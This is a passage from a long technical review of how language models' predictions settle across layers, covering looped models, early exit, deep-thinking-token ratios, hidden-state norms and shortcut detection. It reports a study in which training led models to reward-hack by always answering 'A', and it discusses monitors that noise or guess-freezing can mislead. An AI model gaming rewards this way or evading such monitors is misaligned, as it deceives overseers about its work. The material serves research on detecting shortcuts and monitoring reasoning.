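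The two studies' results for GPT-OSS-20B are closer than their rankings suggest. In one, the model skips only 7.26% of its layers on average. In the other, Hu puts its median settling depth at 87% of the way up the stack. Both results place most of the model's decisions near the top.

The disagreement about Llama is larger. Hu estimated that an ideal early exit could skip 7% to 24% of the parameters in the five models that are not mixtures of experts, with the highest share in Llama-3.1-8B. Wei and colleagues got 0.18% of the layers for the closely related Llama3-8B. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study required an early exit to match in the full model. The generated text may matter too. In one of Hu's runs, Llama-3.1-8B fell into a short cycle and produced only 45 different tokens out of 2,048, and repeated tokens may need few layers.

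### Running the same layers again

In an ordinary transformer every layer has its own weights, which is partly why intermediate states are hard to read. A looped model applies the same stack of layers several times, which makes its successive predictions easier to compare. Ouro, an open family of looped language models, can run its stack up to four times for each token. After every loop, an exit gate gives a probability of stopping. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained the gate and the model together on an objective that, for one token, amounts to

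$$\sum_t p_t \,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the prediction error after loop $t$ and $p_t$ is the chance of stopping there. The entropy term $H(p)$ rewards a spread of stopping times. Without it, the gate learns to choose the last loop every time. A further stage of training, which *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes, teaches the gate to continue when another loop would reduce the error.

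In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) turned Ouro-1.4B into a model that gives a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. They trained it to answer after each of eight loops and left the exit gate unchanged. Two artificial tasks let them control how many dependent steps a problem needs. In a liar chain, each person says that another is honest or lying, and the question is whether the last one tells the truth. In the other task, five people swap objects, and the question is who ends up with a particular object. They trained it on problems of up to eight steps.

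| Task | Steps needed | Loop at which the answer settles | Loop at which the gate stops | Accuracy after eight loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar chain | 1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 99.7% |
| Liar chain | 8 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 90.6% |
| Liar chain | 16 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 60.3% |
| Object swaps | 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 99.4% |
| Object swaps | 8 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 75.3% |
| Object swaps | 16 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 50.8% |

This is the clearest evidence here that harder problems need more depth before the answer settles, although the deeper problems were also longer. But the model can keep running after its answer has settled. On one-step liar chains, the answer was in place after one loop, and the gate halted the model only after two or three more.

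The averages also reflect some luck. On eight-step liar chains, the model was right 51.4% of the time after one loop, which is about chance for a yes-or-no question, but its first and last answers still agreed on 48% of those chains. Many answers that seem to settle at once must have been guesses that happened to match the final answer.

Gan and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a broader test of about 10,000 questions. They judged a question's difficulty by how many of three ordinary models got it right. SanSi's answers settled after an average of 1.4 loops when all three models were right, 2.4 when two were right and 3.0 when only one was. The average fell to 2.8 when none were right, in part because SanSi often kept a wrong first answer.

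Of SanSi's answers that never changed after the first loop, 82.2% were right, compared with 35.6% of those that settled only at the eighth. The loop at which an answer settled separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.685, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence alone did better, at 0.795. On 9.5% of the questions with a single correct option, SanSi's answer was wrong and never changed after the first loop. Its average confidence in these answers was slightly higher than in the right answers it reached after first choosing a different one.

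### Does the gate track difficulty?

In the *SanSi* study, the gate let the model run for more loops on harder questions, but within a narrow range. It stopped the model at loop 4 or 5 on 86.5% of the test questions and never before loop 3. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) examined the original Ouro models token by token and found that most tokens exited at loop 2 or 3, none exited at loop 1, and neighbouring tokens usually exited at similar depths. It concludes that these results undermine the claim that Ouro adjusts its computation to difficulty.

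*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a stricter comparison. It averaged the gate's output over each prompt to decide how many loops a question should get, then compared the results with those from randomly assigning the same loop counts. The gate beat random assignment in only one setting, by 88% to 86.1%, a difference of about one question on the 50-question test.

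A model can also settle on an answer early because something has gone wrong. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) added noise to runs of the Ouro models. Mild noise made the models less certain in the first loops. Under strong noise, they fixed their top token earlier than in clean runs and were more certain of it at every loop. A monitor that treated early, confident settling as a sign of an easy question would have misclassified those runs.

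### Loops that never settle

Unlike an ordinary transformer, which ends at its final layer, a looped model has no natural endpoint, since it could always run another loop and change its answer. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained small looped networks with 16 loops on Sudoku, path-finding in graphs and long addition, then ran them for up to 128 loops to study the effect of running longer. They sorted the networks by whether a small disturbance to the internal state shrinks from loop to loop (settling), grows (drifting) or does neither (marginal).

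Among the networks that had learned their task, none of the 17 settling ones lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy from the extra loops. Of the marginal ones, 30% lost more than 10 points, as did 22% of the drifting ones. A short argument explains why settling is safe. Let $\delta_u$ be the distance the state $z$ moves in loop $u$, and let $\mu(z_t)$ be how far it could move from its position at loop $t$ without changing the answer. If

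$$\sum_{u \ge t} \delta_u < \mu(z_t)$$

then the answer is final, because all the remaining movement added together is too small to change it. If the total has no limit, an answer that has stayed the same for many loops may still flip in the next one.

A network can settle without reaching the right answer. When the researchers removed the connections between cells in the same row, column or box, their Sudoku network settled more strongly than any other version but solved no puzzles.

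An answer can also stop changing while the model's internal state continues to change. Viakhirev and colleagues followed 2,585 tokens through Huginn-3.5B, a larger looped language model, and the internal state did not settle for any of them. The answers still stopped changing, at a point unrelated to difficulty. On a carrying task, accuracy was 69% after 8 loops and zero from 32 loops on, when the answer to every input had frozen on the same wrong token. They call this "guess-freezing", and a rule that waits for a stable answer cannot distinguish it from a finished calculation.

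### What counts as early for a given model

Detecting shortcut answers therefore requires knowing what is normal for the model and measure in use. In Hu's sample, a token that settles 70% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's layers is among the earliest 15% to settle. The same depth is unremarkable in Llama-3.1-8B, where about two-thirds of tokens settle before the last quarter of the layers.

The stopping rule can also impose a minimum depth. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), the rule for Huginn compares two successive states and the scheduler needs one more step, so no token can exit before loop 3, however easy it is.

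For the stone question, the useful comparison is between the answer letter in the leaked version and the same model's answer letters, read with the same rule, on questions it is known to have worked out or recalled. The difference may be hard to see, because Wei and colleagues found that the similarity between intermediate and final hidden states varied little across inputs in almost every model. This means that much of a depth reading reflects the model rather than the input. A copied D would be detectable only if it settled earlier than the model's ordinary variation on answer letters could explain.

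## Does a later settling layer mean more reasoning?

Even within one model, some tokens settle at much later layers than others. The idea that late settling shows reasoning conflates three claims: the settling layer may depend on the type of token, the difficulty of the problem, or how much reasoning the model does to reach its answer. The evidence is good for token type, mixed for difficulty and weak for reasoning, although a link with reasoning would help most in finding shortcuts.

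### Function words, names and answer letters

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on four older open models to compare parts of speech. They recorded the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened at around layer 5 on average for words such as "the", and at nearly layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top-ranked token matched the final prediction almost twice as often when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

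This fits the finding that very common tokens dominate the early predictions. That bias seems to come from the model rather than from the tuned lens, which could favour common tokens because they count for more in its training. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction.

They also looked at recalled facts, keeping only correct answers. In Pythia-6.9B, a one-token answer first became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 15. In a three-token answer, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. With an answer like "New York City", the model has to find the right place before it can write "New", but "York" and "City" then follow easily.

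Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer takes more layers to settle because the model is also preparing the rest. But rarer names tend to split into more tokens, so the longer answers may have been more obscure. The gap between short and long answers disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact, though the later tokens of a long answer still mostly settled in earlier layers than its first. Gupta and colleagues speculate that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort, but they did not test this.

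On multiple-choice questions, the models usually collected the permitted answers in the first half of the network and chose among them in the second. Patching supported this account in all four models. In Llama3-8B, however, the lens placed the change between stages too late, because the top tokens kept including lowercase option letters and the word "neutral", which was not a permitted answer on the sentiment task.

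A bias like the one towards option A on MMLU also appeared on the sentiment task, where Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last layer. An answer of "negative" would therefore settle late even if the review was easy to judge.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the link with difficulty by interfering with the computation. They skipped one layer at a time, passing its input on unchanged, and measured how much this altered what each later layer added to the residual stream. If $\Delta_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ is the normal contribution of layer $\ell$ and $\bar\Delta_\ell$ is its contribution after the skip, the effect is

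$$\frac{\|\Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell\|}{\|\Delta_\ell\|}$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later layers' contributions relatively little. It changed the prediction for the current token but had almost no effect on the computation for later tokens, apart from a few layers at the top. Logit lens readings began to approach the final prediction near the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token and does not build intermediate results for later layers to use.

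They then asked whether harder problems shift the work upwards. If $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later tokens, their depth score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

A model that relied more on its upper layers would have a higher score. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of the MATH competition problems and did not rise with the number of facts a model had to link in MQuAKE questions. A separate test on an arithmetic problem overwrote the state of one token at a time with an uninformative average. Overwriting had an effect until about the middle of the network for all the tokens, including those needed only for the later steps of the calculation.

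These results cast doubt on the usual reading of a high DTR as a sign of more reasoning. The DTR counts tokens that settle in the last 15% of the layers, well inside the half that mostly refines probabilities. A token may settle there because the model is still choosing between similarly likely tokens, as Wei and colleagues observed in GPT-OSS-20B, rather than finishing a long calculation.

The depth score, though, measures effects on later tokens, while settling depth concerns the current one, so one could stay flat while the other rose. Csordás and colleagues also used only 20 examples per difficulty level. Small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so a transformer can vary the depth it uses. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of data made only a marginal difference.

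Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, reached the opposite conclusion about difficulty. Instead of decoding an intermediate state directly, they first pass it through the model's own last $m$ layers. They then average the probability of the top-ranked tokens over the whole response, which gives a confidence $C_k$ for each layer $k$. Their measure of effort, the "refinement area", adds up the missing confidence:

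$$\Omega = \sum_{k \ge i_0} (1 - C_k)$$

Here $i_0$ is the layer where confidence begins its steady climb. A model that stays unsure for many layers has a large area.

Lu and colleagues compared an easy and a hard dataset in each of four fields, using eight models. The hard dataset had the larger area in almost every comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the area was 1.78 for simple coding tasks and 3.05 for difficult ones. The differences were small in logic and general knowledge. For each model, they chose the $m$ from 1, 3 and 5 that gave the widest gap between easy and hard, which exaggerates the gap's size. The direction of the gap was mostly the same without any extra layers.

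A bigger problem is that the easy and hard datasets require different kinds of text. A one-line command and a full program contain different mixtures of names, symbols and punctuation, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could change the average settling layer. A fairer test would compare the same kind of token on easy and hard questions. The *SanSi* study came close, because its looped model chose from a list of options. That model settled later when a problem needed more steps. So difficulty can delay an answer in a model that reuses its layers, but there is less reason to expect the same in an ordinary transformer.

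### Deep-thinking tokens and correct answers

The main evidence for a link with reasoning comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested whether responses with a higher DTR are more often correct. They used eight model variants: two sizes of GPT-OSS at three reasoning levels each, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). Each variant answered every question 25 times.

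They sorted the responses into five equal groups by DTR and calculated the correlation between DTR and accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 over all 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The best confidence measure, self-certainty, averaged 0.605. Self-certainty is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. Shorter length averaged 0.594, meaning that shorter responses were usually more accurate.

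Averaging each variant's results over the four benchmarks shows where the DTR's lead comes from:

| Model variant | DTR | Self-certainty | Shorter length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 0.76 | 0.86 | −0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
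| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The DTR's lead over shorter length depends on a single variant, GPT-OSS-120B at its low setting, where longer responses did better. Without that variant, the average correlation with accuracy is 0.75 for shorter length and 0.68 for the DTR. The DTR also correlated negatively with accuracy in two cases on AIME 2024, at −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at its medium setting and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B. On AIME 2025, a very similar set of problems, Qwen3-30B's correlation was 0.855.

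The choice of distance measure also matters. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.698 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Why five averages make a weak signal look strong

These correlations all describe groups of responses, and group averages hide most of the variation between individual answers. Suppose the five groups, from lowest to highest DTR, are 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62% correct, and their average DTRs are evenly spaced. The five points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1. But a response in the top group is only four percentage points more likely to be correct than one in the bottom group. Using these groups to separate right answers from wrong ones would give an AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

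With so few points, large correlations also arise easily by chance. Five pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues averaged over 30 random seeds, which makes the figures more stable, but they still aren't predictions about single answers.

Two tests of low entropy as a confidence measure show the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues also tested this measure, and its grouped correlation with accuracy was 0.911 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort on GPQA Diamond. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, used essentially the same measure to judge single answers with the same model and benchmark, and it scored 0.57. A monitor would need a single-answer score for the DTR, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

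The groups may also mix easy and hard questions, since Chen and colleagues do not mention sorting the responses to each question separately. If so, easy questions alone could produce the correlation, because models tend to answer them correctly and briefly, and brief responses tend to have a higher DTR. A high DTR would then indicate that the question was easy for the model.

Chen and colleagues' results show how response length can distort the ratio. The competition response mentioned earlier, with a DTR of 19.0% and about 700 deep-thinking tokens, was correct. An incorrect response to the same problem had a lower DTR, 13.9%, but it contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens because it was 27,724 tokens long. Measured by the number of deep-thinking tokens, the incorrect response took over five times the effort. Similarly, raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level improved its accuracy but lowered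 its DTR. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at higher levels, and they warn that the DTR may not be comparable across models or settings.

### Choosing between answers to the same question

Chen and colleagues' second experiment compares only responses to the same question. Their method, Think@n, draws 48 responses to a question, calculates the DTR of each from its first 50 tokens, and drops the half with the lowest DTRs. It then chooses the answer by majority vote among the remaining 24.

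With GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, Think@n scored 94.7% on AIME 2025, against 92.7% for a vote among all 48 responses. On GPQA Diamond it scored 74.7%, against 73.8% for the full vote, but selection by self-certainty scored higher, at 76.0%. Think@n matched or beat the full vote in all eight comparisons across two models, using about half as many tokens.

Any method that drops half the responses early will save about half the tokens, so the case for the DTR depends on the gain in accuracy. That gain is small, since two percentage points on AIME 2025 is less than one of the 30 problems. Still, a consistent result within questions is better evidence than the grouped correlations.

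It is less clear what the DTR detects here. Calculating it from the first 50 tokens worked better than using the first 100, and about as well as using the whole response. In the two responses that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the first 50 tokens do little more than restate the geometry problem, so a high DTR at that point can't reflect solving it. It may reflect a more careful reading of the problem or a writing style that tends to go with correct answers.

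### The size of the hidden state

Other researchers have looked for effort in the hidden states themselves, without turning them into predictions. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, use the norm, or length, of the vector:

$$\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

To connect the norm with reasoning, they trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, a small network that re-expresses a hidden state as a few active features out of a large set. They labelled as "reasoning features" those most active when a model wrote a chain of thought, compared with when it answered directly. Across layers, the norm and the activity of these features had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 in four models.

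Both quantities rise steeply in roughly the last quarter of the layers, so a high correlation across layers is unsurprising. As Csordás and colleagues point out, the norm should grow with depth anyway because every layer adds to the residual stream. The correlation doesn't show which answers took more reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also shrank states with unusually large norms to a tenth of their size. In Qwen3-14B, doing this for 0.5% of tokens in each layer of the last quarter of the network cut accuracy on GPQA from 58.8% to 28.8%. Doing it for the same share of randomly chosen tokens cut accuracy only to 53.3%. Large states clearly matter, but perhaps not for reasoning in particular. In the example printed in the paper, the model stops producing coherent sentences, which would ruin its answer to almost any question.

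The norm and the settling depth can also conflict on the same words. In the upper layers of Qwen3-8B, the tokens that stand out for their large norms include "and", "if" and "but", which Zhang and colleagues interpret as points where the model directs its reasoning. Yet "and" is typically an easy token when measured by settling depth. Some of this conflict may come from how they summed the norms for each word, which makes common words prominent, but the two can't both be simple measures of effort.

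Response length is a problem here too. Zhang and colleagues choose among responses by adding up the norm over every token, which favours long responses because each extra token raises the score. They report better accuracy than the average response, but Chen and colleagues found that short responses were usually more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the norm is not a pure measure of reasoning, and that its level in each layer and the size of its spikes vary with the subject of the question.

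### Movement from one token to the next

Furuya and Tanimura's measure, StALT, tracks how far the hidden state moves between neighbouring tokens:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{t,\ell}\,\|h_{t,\ell} - h_{t-1,\ell}\|_2$$

The weights $w_{t,\ell}$ add up to one for each token and are largest for the layers that change the token's state most. The total is divided by the number of steps, so a response doesn't score higher merely for being longer.

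Furuya and Tanimura tested StALT on individual answers, so their scores are more modest and more informative than grouped correlations. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, StALT separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.60 to 0.78 across five reasoning models. Preferring the shorter response scored 0.63 to 0.78. StALT did slightly better than length for Qwen3-8B (0.74 against 0.70), but much worse for GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA Diamond (0.60 against 0.77). In one model, StALT still predicted accuracy among responses of similar length, so it is not only a measure of length.

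Their interventions give more direct evidence about reasoning. StALT rose when they turned on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the test problems, StALT fell steadily while accuracy improved slightly. We would expect this pattern if the model had begun to recall solutions it used to work out, but fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, which could also explain the fall in StALT.

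They also put part or all of a worked solution in the prompt, which encourages the model to copy. StALT fell among both correct and incorrect responses. But when the prompt contained the full solution, the average over all responses returned almost to its starting level, because more responses were correct and correct responses have higher StALT. A monitor that can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones could therefore miss the drop.

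## Do guesses settle earlier than worked-out answers?

The link between early layers and easy answers comes from image classifiers, where one forward pass produces one label. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, defined an image's "prediction depth" as the earliest layer from which the label matches the network's final one and no longer changes. They read a label from each layer by taking a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar states there. The labels of clear images settled in early layers, while those of confusing or mislabelled images settled late.

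They then trained 250 copies of a network on different random subsets of the data. On images with a low prediction depth, the copies were more often right, and they agreed with one another even when they were all wrong. On images with a high depth, the label often depended on the random subset and the starting weights. These labels are about as close to guesses as an image classifier gets, and they settled late.

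In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) used prediction depth to look for shortcuts. They placed one picture above another and trained a network to classify the bottom one, but during training the top one also predicted the label perfectly. When the top picture was a handwritten digit (average depth 2.2) and the bottom one an item of clothing (3.9), the network relied on the digit. With the top half blanked out, its accuracy was only 50.75%, about chance. When the top picture was a photograph of a plane or car (6.8) instead, accuracy in the same test was 98.95%. The misleading feature harmed accuracy only when it was easier than the real one. Murali and colleagues therefore treat a cluster of very early predictions as a warning sign, but a task with no shortcut can be just as easy.

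Shortcuts also affect more than the early layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some blocks of layers in image networks on clean data and others on data with a shortcut. No single block accounted for the loss of accuracy. Shallow layers mostly encoded the misleading cue, and deep layers mostly lost the features needed for the real task.

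Belrose and colleagues adapted the settling rule to language models for the tuned lens, but its interpretation fits these models less well. A language model has to work out which answers the prompt permits before it can select one, and it may process a cue many tokens before it answers. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews and found attention heads that pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. The decision comes early in the text, but this doesn't show that the label settles in an early layer.

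### Tempting answers in the middle layers

Some questions have a wrong answer that comes to mind first. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but many people think of 10. In *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, Hu and Franke (2024) tested language models on such cognitive reflection tasks. Their logit lens readings suggested that the intuitive answer scored higher in early layers, even when the model's final answer was correct.

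Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, followed this up with 18 models of 124 million to 405 billion parameters. They compared questions that have a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, with questions that don't. At each layer they calculated

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{incorrect})$$

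Their "time to decision" is the first layer from which $\Delta_\ell$ never drops below zero. (Their formula takes a maximum where this description needs a minimum.) Their "change of mind" measures how far the model retreats from its strongest preference for the wrong answer. With $m = \min_\ell \Delta_\ell$, it is

$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & m \ge 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & m < 0 \end{cases}$$

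The change of mind is 2 if $\Delta_\ell$ falls to −2 and ends at 1, but zero if it falls to −2 and stays there.

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting answer, but change of mind did not follow this pattern in gender bias and logical syllogisms, the two domains that call for reasoning. Time to decision is hard to interpret because a model that never favours the correct answer gets the highest possible value. A model that favours the wrong answer, Chicago, from layer 3 onward would count as the slowest to decide. Some of the apparent delay on questions with a tempting answer may therefore come from wrong answers.

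On the capital-city questions with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-2 ranked the wrong answer higher throughout, OLMo-2 13B switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and Llama-3.1 405B ranked the right one higher throughout. Settling depth would therefore be low for both GPT-2 and Llama, even though only Llama answers correctly.

### Answers that are present but not yet usable

A late-settling answer may also have been in the hidden state for some time. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, asked 16 models for the output of short Python programs, always a single digit. They tested the hidden state just before the answer in two ways:

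1. A linear probe tries to read the correct digit from the state at each layer. If it succeeds, the answer is "available".
2. The researchers copy the same state into a run that contains the question but not the program. If the model's remaining layers produce the correct digit, and the probe also succeeds at that layer, the answer is "ready".

For the second test, they subtract the scores the model gives without the copied state, because the question alone makes some digits more likely.

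In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, answers became available an average of 10.7 layers before they became ready. Across the 16 models, the gap was 24% to 42% of the network's depth. The average gap was still about 10 layers when the probe had to succeed at two or three layers in a row, a stricter test used because a probe can succeed at a single layer by chance.

If an answer became available during a run, they assigned the run to one of four outcomes. The table gives each outcome's share of these runs for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three of the six types of program.

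| Outcome | What happens | Tracking values | Arithmetic | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The correct answer becomes ready, and the model gives it | 70.8% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| Overprocessed | The correct answer becomes ready, but the model gives another | 13.8% | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Misresolved | The correct answer never becomes ready, and the last layers favour one wrong digit | 5.4% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
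| Unresolved | The correct answer never becomes ready, and the last layers favour no digit strongly | 9.9% | 26.7% | 39.6% |

The type of failure varied with what made the program harder. Going from two arithmetic steps to four raised the overprocessed share from 25.4% to 47.5%. Going from one level of function calls to three raised the unresolved share from 19.1% to 57.4%.

"Overprocessed" implies that the model computed the answer and then lost it. To test this, Chen, Guo and colleagues blended the ready state back in two layers later, which corrected 47.8% of the overprocessed errors on average. But among arithmetic problems the model had originally solved, only 60% stayed correct after the intervention. Some of the overprocessed answers may have been brief coincidences, since about a quarter of the ready answers no longer qualified when the test required three successive layers.

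When the answer never became ready, the model still gave the correct digit in 17.7% of runs, against 10% for random digits. Among these runs in the value-tracking programs, the correct digit appeared in the program's text much more often when the model was right than when it was wrong. The model may have guessed by picking a digit from the text, which would give it better odds than chance.

On the stone question, a probe might detect C a third of the way up the network, while the logit lens shows nothing until near the top. If later layers replaced C with D, the result would look like a late guess even though the model had worked out the answer.

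### Do memorised answers settle early?

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared newly released mathematics problems with older ones that a model had probably memorised. The researchers counted a problem as memorised if the model, given part of its text, reproduced the rest exactly. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the ten digits across the model's layers at the first position of the answer, and trained a small classifier on these readings. A preference for particular digits tended to form earlier on memorised problems. The classifier separated the two groups with scores of 0.905 to 0.982 in four models.

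The two groups came from different problem sets, so the classifier may have learned differences in style or difficulty. Another experiment avoided this by fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of problems and applying the same classifier before and after. The classifier flagged 2.2% of the problems as memorised before fine-tuning and 45.1% after. The share of problem texts the model could complete exactly rose from 17.8% to 78.5%. Fine-tuning changed the layer readings, but the classifier still missed more than half of the problems the model had trained on.

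An "early" answer may still emerge well past the first few layers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to good reasoning, some of them for wrong answers. The training still improved the model's results on benchmarks it had probably memorised. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20 of 28, about two-thirds of the way up. When they copied activations from the trained model into the original one, the gain in accuracy was large at those layers and dropped sharply at layer 21, but it was also large at earlier layers, so this test alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. Scaling particular neurons in those layers gave better evidence, because it strengthened or suppressed the use of memorised answers.

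### Layer readings as a test of correctness

If guesses and worked-out answers develop differently across the layers, those differences should help predict which answers are right. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on lens readings such as the entropy at each layer and the rank of the token the model eventually chose. Across six models, the logit lens classifiers separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.711 to 0.939 on MMLU and 0.747 to 0.847 on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Asking the models to rate their confidence in their own MMLU answers gave scores of only 0.501 to 0.629.

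It is fairer to compare settling time with the model's final probability distribution. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers using every layer except the last did better than classifiers using only the last, in all six models. But when a classifier had all the layers, the most useful features on TriviaQA came from the final one, and the last five or so layers generally mattered more than the rest. The classifiers without the last layer also had many more features than those using only the last, including some from the layers just before it. Their advantage may therefore come from combining many measures of confidence rather than from detecting when the answer settled. In the looped model *SanSi*, settling time alone predicted correctness less well than confidence did.

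Liu and colleagues also measured how much the feed-forward blocks changed each prediction, as a rough sign of recalled knowledge. This measure predicted correctness fairly well on TriviaQA, with scores of 0.715 to 0.768, but its scores on MMLU never exceeded 0.555. A signal that works when the model writes out a fact may therefore fail when the model only has to give a letter.

Chen, Guo and colleagues built a measure that uses the last quarter of the layers and doesn't need the correct answer. It is high when the model's remaining layers strongly favour one digit and the probe agrees. The measure separated resolved runs from the other outcomes with a score of 0.850. Neither study shows whether the model worked out a correct answer, remembered it or guessed it by luck, because both studies count all three as correct.

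### Shortcuts learned in training

Training can also create a habit of guessing. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on four-option school mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but a model could earn the same rewards by always choosing A.

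When the options were shuffled at test time, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right. A version trained on shuffled options chose A 33% of the time and got about 67% right. Some larger Qwen2.5 models were less prone to this habit. Some models also chose A more often outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it on 77% of a small set of MMLU questions, up from 27%.

Some models still did the mathematics. A judge model found that in 66% of cases, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer but its final letter was wrong. A stricter check, which required the last number in the reasoning to be correct, put this at 19%. For the version trained on shuffled options, the figures were 6% and zero. Mishra and colleagues used the models' outputs to measure the habit of answering A, so their results don't show the layer at which that answer settles.

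Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, looked inside models that had learned shortcuts during fine-tuning. In one setting, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, a "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" label gave the answer away. At each layer, Singh trained one probe to read the correct label and another to read the shortcut, then compared the directions the two probes used:

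$$\text{entanglement} = |\cos(w_{\text{task}}, w_{\text{shortcut}})|$$

An entanglement value near zero means the hidden state keeps the two kinds of information apart. When 99% of the training reviews contained the capitalisation cue, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 49.0%, from 93.2% without the cue, and entanglement in the deep layers was high. With the speaker labels, probes could still read the shortcut easily, but entanglement was near zero. Singh concludes that a shortcut does most harm when its direction lines up with the task's, and that being readable is not enough to make a shortcut harmful.

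The results for Llama only partly support this. When speaker labels were the shortcut, its accuracy was still 30 percentage points lower on reviews without them than on reviews with them. A shortcut based on word overlap between two sentences produced a gap of only 15 points, although its entanglement was higher. Low entanglement therefore doesn't mean a shortcut is harmless.

### Four kinds of answer

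The table applies these findings to multiple-choice questions. It gives expectations, not measurements.

| Kind of answer | Expected course through the layers | Final confidence | After shuffling the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised fact | Leads from the early or middle layers and stays ahead | Usually high | The letter follows the fact |
| Guess from option bias | One letter leads as soon as the model has collected the options | High if the bias is strong | The letter stays the same |
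| Guess among equal options | The letters may swap places until the end | Low | The choice may change either way |
| Multi-step solution | A probe may find it well before the lens does | High if the model can solve the problem | The letter follows the solution |

Early settling can't distinguish a memorised fact from a biased guess, because neither requires the model to work through the problem. Recalling "4 seconds" might take slightly longer than guessing, since the model still has to match the answer to an option, but that delay would disappear if the model had also memorised the option's letter. Confidence may not distinguish them either, because a model that chooses A 99% of the time is likely to choose it with high confidence.

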